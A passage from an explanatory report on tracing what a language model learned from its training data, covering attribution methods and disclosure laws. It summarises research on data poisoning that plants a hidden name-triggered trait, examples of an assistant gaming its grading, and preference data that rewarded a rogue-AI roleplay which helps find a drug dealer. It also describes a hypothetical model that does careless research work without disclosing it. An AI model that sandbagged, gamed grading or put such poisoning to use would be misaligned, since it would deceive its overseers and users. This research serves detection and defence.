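A company can also replace a closed model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an output and the exact model and settings that produced it. Until companies provide this, the linguist should save her 200 translations with the date and the reported version before she asks the company for anything. Otherwise she could later be unable to tell whether the company's records describe the model she tested.

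### Catching a false record

Inference can sometimes expose a mistake in the records. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models tend to predict texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the data, only models descended from that training run should show a correlation between their predictions and the order of the texts. The correlation is tiny, but it becomes clear over thousands of texts. The researchers tested more than 40 models fine-tuned by others from Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the probability that a correlation so strong would arise by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

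They also tested pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that many researchers use to study training. Its name and documentation indicate a deduplicated dataset, but its predictions followed the order of the original dataset. The probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻⁶⁰. The developers had apparently trained the model on the wrong version. Hashes of the two datasets would not have revealed the mistake, because each hash would still have matched its file.

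This test works only because the developers published the order of the training data, so a good record also makes later checks more powerful. The linguist could challenge a false record more simply. If the model reproduced the schoolteacher's misspellings but the company's manifest contained no version of the glossary, the company would need to explain how the model learned them.

She would still need the records to find out which website the text came from, what it looked like after cleaning, and when and how often the company trained on it. None of these methods would lead her to a phrasebook she had never heard of, but she could find it by searching the company's stored training data for words in the language.

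## Showing which data caused a capability

Suppose the company opens all its records, and an exact replay confirms that it trained the model on the glossary. The model translates 85 of the linguist's 200 sentences correctly. She still doesn't know how many it would have translated correctly if it hadn't been trained on the glossary.

To find out, she has to compare training with the glossary to training without it. If *D* is all the data the company used and *S* is the part she suspects, the effect of *S* is:

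```
effect of S = average score after training on D
              − average score after training on D without S
```

Each average covers several runs with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can score differently by chance. Suppose five runs on all the data score 84, 90, 79, 88 and 84, and five runs without the glossary score 12, 15, 9, 14 and 10. The averages are 85 and 12, so the glossary's effect is 73 sentences, with a standard error of about 2. Ten runs are enough to detect an effect that large, but far too few to detect the effect of a document that adds one sentence to the score.

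Even a complete custody record can't supply this number, because it describes the run that produced the model and the second average comes from runs the company never carried out.

The linguist also has to decide whether to replace *S* with other text or shorten the run. She has to remove the glossary at the right stage, too. Deleting it from the final mix works, but blocking one of the five websites and repeating the crawl would only let in another copy.

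### Causes that overlap or combine

Now suppose the five copies differed enough that deduplication kept them all, and the company also trained the model on a grammar of the language. The table gives invented average scores for five versions of the training data.

| Removed from the data | Average score out of 200 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | – |
| One copy of the glossary | 85 | 0 |
| All five copies | 12 | 73 |
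| The grammar | 15 | 70 |
| All five copies and the grammar | 5 | 80 |

If the training data contains five copies of a passage, removing any one of them changes nothing, because the model can learn the words from the other four. An investigator who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although together they account for most of the skill. This is called overdetermination, as when two fires reach a house at once and either would have burned it down.

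The glossary and the grammar have the opposite problem. The model needs both, so removing either one destroys most of the skill. Removing the glossary loses 73 of the 85 correct translations, and removing the grammar loses 70. Those losses add up to 143, but removing both loses only 80. We therefore can't treat each loss as the number of translations that source caused.

If the schoolteacher and the grammar's author wanted to divide a payment, they could use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It averages each source's contribution across every order in which the company could have added the sources. On these figures, the glossary gets 41.5 sentences and the grammar 38.5, for a total of 80. Neither figure predicts what would happen if the company removed one source.

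The effect of a dataset can also depend on harmless-looking data added to it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) builds on experiments in subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from number lists written by another model. The researchers told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model fine-tuned on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that Qwen had written for other users without the German instruction, a new student gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long on only the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

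The researchers found a weaker version of this with harmful data. In the examples, an assistant gamed the grading of its work under an instruction to care only about passing. A model fine-tuned on 970 of these examples gave misaligned answers to at most 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with ordinary answers under a normal instruction, the rate under the first instruction rose to 15.7%.

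Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. In the 5,000 German-influenced lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly ties the German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. For *p* poisoned and *n* clean examples, their model predicts that the student learns this share of the trait:

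```
1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))
```

Here *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. For illustration, if *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone pass on about 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%.

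Removing either the clean lists or the poisoned ones eliminates the German answers, so by our definition both sets caused them equally. For the same reason, an auditor can't clear a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone. Most people would still blame the poisoned lists, so a measured effect doesn't settle who is at fault. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models and a simple image classifier on data they built for the purpose, so we don't know how often this happens in ordinary training.

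Some behaviours can't be traced to a small set of training examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes fine-tuning Olmo 3 on narrow slices of its data, such as coding examples alone. This still produced many of the same broad behaviours as the full data. The best guess in the post is that almost any of these examples shifts the model into acting like an assistant, which brings the behaviours with it. Refusing requests was the main exception, and seemed to depend much more on particular examples.

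### Retraining without the data

The most direct method is to run the comparison. For a model like the larger Olmo 3, ten complete training runs at $2.75 million each would cost $27.5 million and test only one suspected set of data. Researchers therefore usually work with small models or repeat only the last stages of training.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran pretraining experiments of this kind. They analysed the grammar of up to 5.6 billion tokens of English text, removed every sentence in which their filter found a particular construction, and trained one model on the full text and another on what was left. They then tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one.

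One test covered words such as "anymore", which most English speakers use only with a negative. The full model scored sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" above "I'm playing anymore" in 86% of 100 pairs. The model trained without such sentences did so in 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. So the full model does seem to have learned this rule from the removed sentences.

Facts were much harder to remove. The researchers trained models on Wikipedia and tested them on facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", whose two names appeared together at least ten times. They removed every sentence they could find with both names, and some with only the rarer one, but accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, but these figures imply that it also got about 160 right that the full model got wrong. With fewer mentions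 of Warsaw, for example, it could stop giving Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic and correctly give Prague.

An average score can therefore hide large changes in both directions. The filters may also have missed relevant sentences, which would make the effect look too small. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each version once and shuffled the two versions' data independently, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

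Small experiments may not predict what happens in a large model. When Briakou and colleagues removed translation pairs, translation quality fell less in their larger models. If the company tests the glossary on a model a tenth of the size, the released model may depend on the glossary less than the small one does.

Some developers try to avoid a second training run. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a system that traces unusual outputs to a data source or processing step and corrects the problem while pretraining continues. This is a sensible way to repair a model, but it gives weaker evidence of cause than a second run would. If the unusual outputs stop, the correction may have worked, or further training alone may have removed them.

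### Influence functions

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining. The best-known method, influence functions, compares the gradients of two texts. If the glossary and a test sentence call for similar changes to the weights, training on the glossary should help with the sentence. The formula is:

```
influence = ∇L(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(document)
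```

The two ∇L terms are the gradients for the test sentence and the document. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on all the training data curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, moving a weight quickly raises the loss on the other data, so one document can't move that weight far.

For a model with only two weights, suppose the test sentence has gradients of 3 and 1, the glossary has 2 and 4, and a phrasebook has 1 and 7. If we ignore the curvature, we multiply matching gradients and add the results:

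```
glossary:    3×2 + 1×4 = 10
phrasebook:  3×1 + 1×7 = 10
```

The two documents tie. If the curvature is 2 for the first weight and 8 for the second, we divide each product by it:

```
glossary:    6/2 + 4/8 = 3.5
phrasebook:  3/2 + 7/8 = 2.4
```

Now the glossary comes out ahead, because the phrasebook mostly calls for changes to a weight that the other data hold in place.

The formula is based on a fully trained model whose loss would rise if its weights moved in any direction. Real language models rarely meet either condition. The formula also estimates the effect of giving one document very slightly less weight, so it can miss effects that come only from a group of documents, such as the five copies of the glossary.

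The Hessian is also far too large to compute, because for a model with a billion weights it has a billion billion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three approximations that also compress the gradients. GradSim ignores curvature, as in our first calculation. TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients. K-FAC estimates it for each layer of the model as a combination of two much smaller tables. TrackStar and K-FAC require an extra pass over the training data.

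The researchers knew which sentences their models had learned each construction from, because removing those sentences had removed the skill. They could therefore check whether each method found those sentences among about five million. To focus on the construction itself, they ranked sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct test sentence than the wrong one. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that contained what the researchers were looking for, using the best result from any of the three methods.

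| Tested skill | Relevant sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | up to 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mostly public-domain text | up to 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest. These results are much better than picking sentences at random, but an investigator who treated every highly ranked sentence as a cause would often be wrong.

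Some of the apparent mistakes were useful. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but could still help a model learn that the word goes with "boy". For facts, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked highest for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Other apparent mistakes happened because the method scaled all gradients to the same length. This gave very short texts too much weight, so fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly.

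The experiments took 1,730 hours of GPU time, including failed runs, for models that are tiny by current standards. Applying the method to trillions of tokens would take far more. An investigator can reduce this by searching only a sample, but in the glossary case a sample could easily leave out the one document that matters.

Influence scores are more useful for choosing what to remove in a retraining experiment. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study in which William Dai and others did this for 15 grammatical constructions. After filtering out the obvious examples, Dai's team removed the most influential remaining sentences, and accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random.

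Researchers can also add up the scores to see which kinds of text matter most. This suits skills that come from thousands of documents. According to the Allen Institute for AI's article *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty designed such a study to trace Olmo's ability to interpret people's beliefs and emotions.

### Searching for matching text

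Searching the training data for text that resembles the model's output takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute, finds passages in an Olmo model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data. BM25, an older search method, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

A simple word search can find relevant sentences better than influence functions can. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test of "himself" and "herself", all of the top ten sentences found by BM25, a word-search method, were relevant, compared with at most 30% for the influence methods. The test suited BM25 because the sentences in each test pair differed only in that word. BM25 did about as well as the best influence method on word order in questions and worse on the other tests.

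A search for words in the rare language should quickly find the glossary, its copies and any phrasebook. But a match shows only that a document contains similar text. The model may have learned nothing from that document, and the data that caused a behaviour may not resemble it at all.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) describes one such gap. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, shifted which brands Olmo 3 picked when asked to choose. The researchers searched the model's 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice about the 26 kinds of product they had tested. Among the pairs they found, the preferred answer named the brand the model came to pick in only 3, and the rejected answer named it in 1. The brand preferences may have come from indirect associations elsewhere in the data, which this search could not find.

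### Training a model to label its sources

In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to build the provenance record into the model. They gave each dataset a tag and trained on every example in two forms. One was the ordinary question and answer, and the other added a debugging token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a developer later puts that token before a question, the model adds a tag after its answer.

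Researchers trained models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with 8 billion weights, on five datasets, four for instruction tuning and one for a later stage of reinforcement learning. On new examples from the same datasets, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time. Developers could also make a model refuse questions related to a dataset they named. The models refused nearly all such questions and almost none from the other datasets.

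The tags are convenient, but they are weak evidence of cause. A separate model with only 1 billion weights, trained to sort finished answers by dataset, was right about 98% of the time. It had no information about how the main model produced its answers, so a model can score well on this test without information about causes. DebugLM, however, still worked fairly well when the researchers reduced answers to a single letter, which gave outside methods too little text to analyse. But even a correct tag doesn't show how the model would behave without that dataset.

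The method also has to be in place before training. It labels whole datasets, so the model's tag for the glossary might be no more specific than "web crawl".

### How Goodfire traced a drop in refusals

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire made the most complete attempt to connect a real behaviour to individual training examples. They wanted to predict what preference training would teach a model before running the training. They used Dolci, Olmo 3's public set of about 260,000 preference pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

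They first analysed what a model already represents internally when it reads text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the main model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as refusing a request. They then made their predictions in four steps:

1. Group features that tend to be active together, which gave 814 groups.
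2. Sort the preference pairs into 512 topics by the features in both responses, ignoring which response was preferred.
3. Within each topic, measure whether each group of features appears more in the preferred or the rejected responses.
4. Compare that difference with the rest of the dataset, and keep only results that point the same way in both halves of the data.

The comparison in step 4 corrects for patterns that hold across all topics. For example, if preferred responses are longer on every topic, they will contain more of almost every feature, and that difference isn't specific to any one topic.

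The method predicted that training would strengthen refusal on a topic if the preferred responses for that topic contained more refusals than usual. The researchers tested the predictions on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that they had fine-tuned on Olmo's data. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each feature group changed. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, perhaps because many of those kinds each made up only about 0.1% of the data.

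They also planted a behaviour whose cause they knew. They rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning and preference data to mention goblins, a reference to OpenAI's goblins, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half its answers on a set of standard tests. Their methods for keeping a model from learning unwanted behaviour greatly reduced these mentions.

The analysis of the real data also found that some pairs taught the model to comply with unsafe requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a prompt that asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find a drug dealer. The preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses. After preference training on such data, a model tried to help a thriller writer who asked about illegally modifying a gun, a request it had previously refused.

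The researchers found the same general pattern in two Olmo models and two Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights, though the largest was trained on a different preference dataset. After preference training, the models complied with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, so the training seems to have weakened refusal in general.

To test a fix, Bhalla and colleagues gave every response a refusal score, based on the model's internal activity before preference training. They ranked the pairs by how far the rejected response's score exceeded the preferred one's, removed the highest-ranked pairs, and trained again. In other runs, they kept all the pairs but changed the training objective to counteract what the model was learning from them. They also tried adjusting the model's internal activity during training.

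Changing the objective worked best. It was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping unnecessary refusals low, and it preserved much of the improvement in general ability.

The runs that removed pairs compare *D* with *D* without *S*, so they are better evidence about cause than the runs that changed the objective. A changed objective can make a model refuse more than it would have if the bad pairs had never existed, so its success doesn't show how much harm those pairs did. Ai2 (2026) claims only that Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to the examples.

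The method worked less well on narrower behaviours. One group of preference pairs rewarded the model for writing fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. After the researchers filtered out matching examples, preference training still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage, and they suspect that preference training on other material amplified what the model had learned there. If so, an investigator who checked only the preference data would have missed part of the cause.

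Goodfire also tried to stop the model from inventing web links on sensitive topics, recognising which test a question came from, and flattering people who asked nonsensical physics questions. The improvement was statistically reliable only for the invented links, and Goodfire describes that fix as partial.

Both organisations have reasons to present the study favourably, since Goodfire is building these methods into a product and the Allen Institute promotes open models. But the data are public, so others can check the examples. The study depended on having both responses in every pair, the model from just before preference training, and the recipe for repeating that stage. An earlier Goodfire study, *Probe based data attribution*, used similar records. It reports that OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests with formatting instructions before preference training and complied afterward. Checkpoints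 saved before and after that stage showed that the change happened during it.

### When the developer cannot find the cause

A developer with good records of its own training may still fail to find what caused a model's behavior. In a hypothetical case, a company discovers that its model does careless work on one kind of research task without disclosing it.

The company tests its saved checkpoints and finds that the problem grew during reinforcement learning, but it still doesn't know which tasks or rewards were responsible.

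This behaviour would probably be much harder to trace than a drop in refusals. Refusals are easy to recognise in preference pairs, and mentions of goblins are easy to find with a text search. A low-effort attempt at a research task can look like a genuine failure, so the company may not know which saved outputs to examine. The cause might also be a combination of many tasks and rewards, none of which has much effect alone.

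Reinforcement learning also makes the comparison harder, because the model generates much of its own training data. Removing one task slightly changes the model's weights, which changes its answers to every later task. To produce "*D* without *S*", the developer has to repeat the run from where the task was removed and let the model generate new data, rather than just delete lines from a saved file.

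### Records that make the test possible

The linguist needs the company's records to decide what *S* contains. In our invented table, removing all five copies of the glossary lowers the score by 73 sentences, but removing only four may not lower it at all. If the records omit one copy, the company could run an expensive experiment and wrongly conclude that the glossary had no effect. The experiment therefore depends on the list of duplicate addresses, which is in effect the provenance polynomial. *S* must also include any exercises written by an older model that had learned from the glossary.

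She also needs the rest of *D*, including the parts nobody suspects. As the German experiment showed, a dataset can have no effect until it is combined with something harmless in training. If the company keeps only the suspicious files, nobody can test them under the original conditions.

Good records can also greatly reduce the training needed for the test. Suppose they show that the glossary appeared only in a stage like Olmo 3's 100 billion tokens of extra training, which followed about 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. If the company had a checkpoint from just before that stage, it could repeat only that stage, using less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining. Ten runs would use about 18% as many. Averaging the results would account only for randomness in that stage, but that should be enough for an effect as large as 73 sentences.

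To know which checkpoint to use, the company needs a log of when each copy of the glossary appeared in training. If the first copy came early in pretraining, the company would have to restart from before that point and repeat nearly everything. If it had deleted that checkpoint, it would have to pay for pretraining again or test the glossary's effect on a smaller model, which might depend on the glossary more or less than the released model does.

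## Who must keep records and who may check them

To test the glossary's effect, the linguist needs a list of its copies, a log of the training order and a checkpoint from the right moment. As of December 2026, disclosure rules in the European Union, California and Japan do not specifically require the company to keep any of these. The rules mostly call for descriptions of the data, which a company can write even if it can't trace individual pages.

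### The EU's public summary

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has to publish a summary of its training content. The form for it is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment, and open-source developers have to publish one too. Most of the detail stops at whole datasets and websites:

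- the name of each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, and a general description of the others
- for the developer's own crawls, the crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of website, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content
- whether the developer licensed data from rights holders, and for which media
- whether it trained on its users' data, and from which services
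- the name of any model on the market that generated synthetic data, or a description of the model if it is not on the market
- the total amount of text, as one of three ranges

The ranges are so broad that Olmo 3's mix of 5.9 trillion tokens and OPEN-1B's 400 billion would both count as "1 billion to 10 trillion". Developers do not have to give the exact mix.

If the company's own crawler supplied text from 20 million domains, the company would have to list two million of them. A small company could stop at 1,000. A schoolteacher's website with one glossary and a few lessons would probably be too small to be listed. The domain list covers only a developer's own crawls, so if the company took the teacher's pages from Common Crawl instead, it would only have to name Common Crawl and describe in general terms how it selected pages.

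Developers also disagreed about how to compile the list. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported uncertainty over whether to rank domains separately for text, images and other media, and how to measure a domain's size. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but answering is voluntary.

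Developers use the form's section on data processing to explain how they respected publishers' requests not to use their work and how they removed illegal content. The Commission expressly excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable, so the company could complete the form correctly without mentioning the quality filter that kept or rejected the glossary.

### What the authorities can ask for

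*Article 53* of the AI Act also requires developers to prepare technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. The list of contents in Prighter's *Annex XI* is closer to what the linguist needs. It includes the data's provenance, the cleaning and filtering methods, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained and selected the data. For the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the list also includes adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

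A developer could probably meet these requirements with a good description of each dataset, since the list does not specifically require a manifest, hashes or the order of training. Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides a form for the documentation. Developers who sign the code promise to keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model's release. An investigator would have the company's description of its data but might have no data to compare it with.

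The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Few developers published a summary in the meantime. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major developer.

The AI Office can now request documents, examine models and order corrections, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission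 asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a summary, how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a second request risks a fine.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six kinds of investigative step would restart a five-year limit on fines, up to ten years in total. A company might therefore have to account for a model's data long after the engineers who prepared it have left.

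Even so, the AI Office does not plan to settle questions like the linguist's. According to the Commission's notice, the office will supervise the summaries but will not check whether a developer used a specific work. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave gaps if they explain that the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve.

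### California's law and Japan's code

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" that covers 12 topics. The topics, listed in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the dates of collection, any use of synthetic data, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data. A developer that fine-tunes an existing system must publish a summary if the change is substantial.

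The law doesn't require a list of individual works, and developers have kept their summaries general. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users. It doesn't show how the data for one model differed from the data for the next, so if only the newer model could translate, the summary wouldn't help explain why.

AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, but California could probably enforce it under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that it compels speech, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. California responds that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March, a district judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues.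 The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The answer will matter for any later law that tries to require more detail, such as a record for each document.

Japan published a non-binding code on 25 August 2026. Developers may follow each principle or explain publicly why they don't, according to *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026). Those who accept the code publish an overview of their models, training methods, categories of data and collection practices. The code also covers foreign companies that offer generative AI in Japan.

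Japan, unlike the EU and California, has a way for people to ask a developer about a particular web page. A rights holder preparing legal action can give a developer the URL of a work and ask whether the developer trained on material from that page. A user whose output closely resembles an existing work can ask a similar question. The developer should answer or explain why it can't.

Deduplication could make a truthful answer misleading. If the schoolteacher asked about her own website and the company had kept only the copy from site *e*, the company could correctly answer no, even though the model was trained on her glossary. She would have to know about all five websites to ask the right question. The company could answer better by searching for her text.

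| Rule | Level of detail | Filtering | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Sources, large datasets and the largest crawled domains | Only publishers' opt-outs and illegal content | Yes |
| EU technical documentation | Sources and datasets | Yes | Yes, with more detail for systemic-risk models |
| California's AB 2013 | Sources and datasets | Whether and why the developer processed the data | Yes, including substantial fine-tuning |
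| Japan's code | Categories of data, plus questions about one URL | Collection practices in outline | Training methods in outline |

### The missing reasons, and the case for secrecy

Better lists might not be enough, because knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why it is there, as Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions, then describe the process as if it had been orderly. Readers can't see the alternatives the developers considered, so they can't easily contest the choice. Orr gives the example of web crawlers. The public doesn't know how the leading companies' crawlers find new pages or choose which to collect first, and research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected English-language sites.

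The glossary might have been in the corpus because a crawler followed a link, or because an engineer added a list of sites to teach the model rare languages. The text would be the same, but in the second case the company could hardly call the translation skill a surprise. Evidence records can also miss this difference, since handlers record an item's movement more often than the reason for it.

Orr also doubts that more detailed lists would make companies accountable if those lists still contained as little information about the companies' decisions as they do now. That may be right for a campaigner who wants to challenge a company's choices. The linguist has a narrower question, and a list of documents would help her a great deal even if it included no reasons.

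Developers have some good reasons to keep such lists secret. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. A list of pages could also expose personal information or help an attacker choose which expired domains to buy, as Carlini and colleagues did using published lists of images. But these are mainly reasons not to publish the records. A company could still keep them and let an inspector search them in confidence, although it would have to protect them from theft.

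A proposed California law, AB 412, would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they train on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in a Techdirt article that this is practically impossible. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works, and a software company can register code without making it public. This is a strong objection to requiring records of legal status, but it doesn't apply to records of addresses, times and hashes, which a crawler can log without ownership information.

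### Formats for the record

A company that decides to keep records also needs a format that other people's software can read. The W3C's provenance notation can represent almost any process, but several groups have developed formats for narrower purposes.

*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes the two kinds of record in the Apache Software Foundation's Sourcelume project. A dataset record gives a dataset's origin, chain of custody and licence. A training record, which a model's developer publishes, refers to each dataset by a permanent identifier and gives its token count and share of the training mix. The developer marks the disclosure as "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed".

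The value "undisclosed" lets readers tell a developer that refused to publish a training record from one that neglected to. Researchers could then count how many developers refuse, and customers could choose one that doesn't.

Nierbeck and Goodyear state that Sourcelume does not establish whether anyone's claims are true. Readers can follow the identifiers, compare records and check whether the shares add up, but they can't tell from the record whether "complete" is accurate. A company that had secretly trained on the phrasebook could leave it out, adjust the shares and publish a valid record.

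Sourcelume's training record is based on the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. If someone finds a security flaw in a component, the program's users can check the list to see whether they are affected. If someone discovers poisoned data, a model's users could check a list of its datasets in the same way. But an error in a model's list would be much harder to discover, because an inspector can often find a software library inside the finished program, whereas a model's weights contain no recognisable copy of each dataset.

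C2PA, an industry coalition best known for labels that show where images came from, recommends a signed manifest with a hash for each file, because anyone who can change an unsigned list can also change its hashes. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out this weakness in version 2.3 of SPDX, a common format for software bills of materials. A model's manifest can list its training datasets as "ingredients". For a fine-tuned model, the ingredients are the original model and the fine-tuning data. For a checkpoint, they are the previous checkpoint and the data used since then.

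The linguist could use such a manifest to confirm who signed it and that nobody had changed the listed files since. She would still have only the signer's word that the company had trained the model on those files and no others. A C2PA manifest can also include an attestation of the software and hardware that produced the model, which would be better evidence if the hardware had measured the data during training.

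A new project at the US standards organisation NISO has a similar name but a different purpose. According to NISO (2026), a 12-month pilot will develop metadata for tracking provenance and attribution when AI systems retrieve scholarly content to answer a question. Publishers want this because readers may now get an article's findings without visiting the publisher's site. The metadata could show that a chatbot had looked up the glossary during a conversation, but not that a model had learned from it in training.

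### When the law requires deletion

A custodian tries to keep everything, but privacy law may require it to delete some personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it, and people can have their data erased in some circumstances. Exceptions include data that an organisation needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal duty. Keeping data just in case it someday helps explain a model's abilities might not qualify.

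Suppose the schoolteacher's glossary thanks a dozen speakers by name and one of them asks the company to erase the name. The company could delete only that line and record the date, the reason, and the hashes before and after. The edited glossary would almost certainly be good enough for a retraining experiment, since a missing name should have no noticeable effect on the model's ability to translate.

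Deletion disrupts exact replay more, because replay needs the original data. If the erased name was in the data for the 40th step of one of OPEN-1B's 100-step blocks, an auditor could check the first 39 steps but could not reproduce the 40th or continue from it to the next checkpoint. A dishonest company could use a false deletion request to hide poisoned documents in the 61 unchecked steps.

The company can make the gap much smaller if it plans the deletion. Before erasing the name, it could repeat the 40th step with an outside auditor watching, then save the state of the model. Later auditors could start from that saved state. They would have to trust the first auditor on one step instead of trusting the company on 61 steps.

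Keeping a hash of the erased material can also expose personal details. A nine-digit telephone number has only a billion possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. Nobody can reconstruct a whole page from its hash, so the company should hash the whole page and never the individual details.

Copyright settlements can also require deletion. When Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic* in 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. Authors have an interest in that deletion, but an investigator who later wanted to know what a model had learned from those books would have to find the same texts elsewhere, and could show that they matched only if the company had kept the hashes.

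### Records as evidence against their keeper

Companies also have a financial reason not to keep good records. A manifest that lists the glossary helps the linguist, but it also helps a schoolteacher who wants to sue. Orr notes that copyright litigation has encouraged developers to be secretive about their data. Brinsa sees the same problem in Japan's code, since a detailed answer about a URL could give a rights holder the basis for a claim. He expects the companies with the cleanest data to be the most willing to join, so a voluntary scheme could mostly document companies that already had good records.

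A claim about training may fail without records of what the model was trained on. In *Like Company v Google*, a news publisher sued over Google's Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court hearing the case asked the EU's Court of Justice several questions, including two about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court that those two were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. It accepted the questions about the chatbot's answers, since the chatbot had presumably used the articles to produce them. The judges do not have to follow this advice.

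We can't tell from this whether Google trained on the articles, but the case shows that the company benefits when nobody outside it knows. The claimant usually has to prove use, so a company with no records may already be fairly safe. Good records could still protect developers from false accusations, as they sometimes say, since a complete manifest could clear a company that had never used the glossary.

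A dispute between OpenAI and a group of writers shows how evidence about training data can be lost. Court documents unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books it had used to train GPT-3. The company said it deleted them in 2022 because it no longer used them. The writers did not sue until 2023, so they could not search those files.

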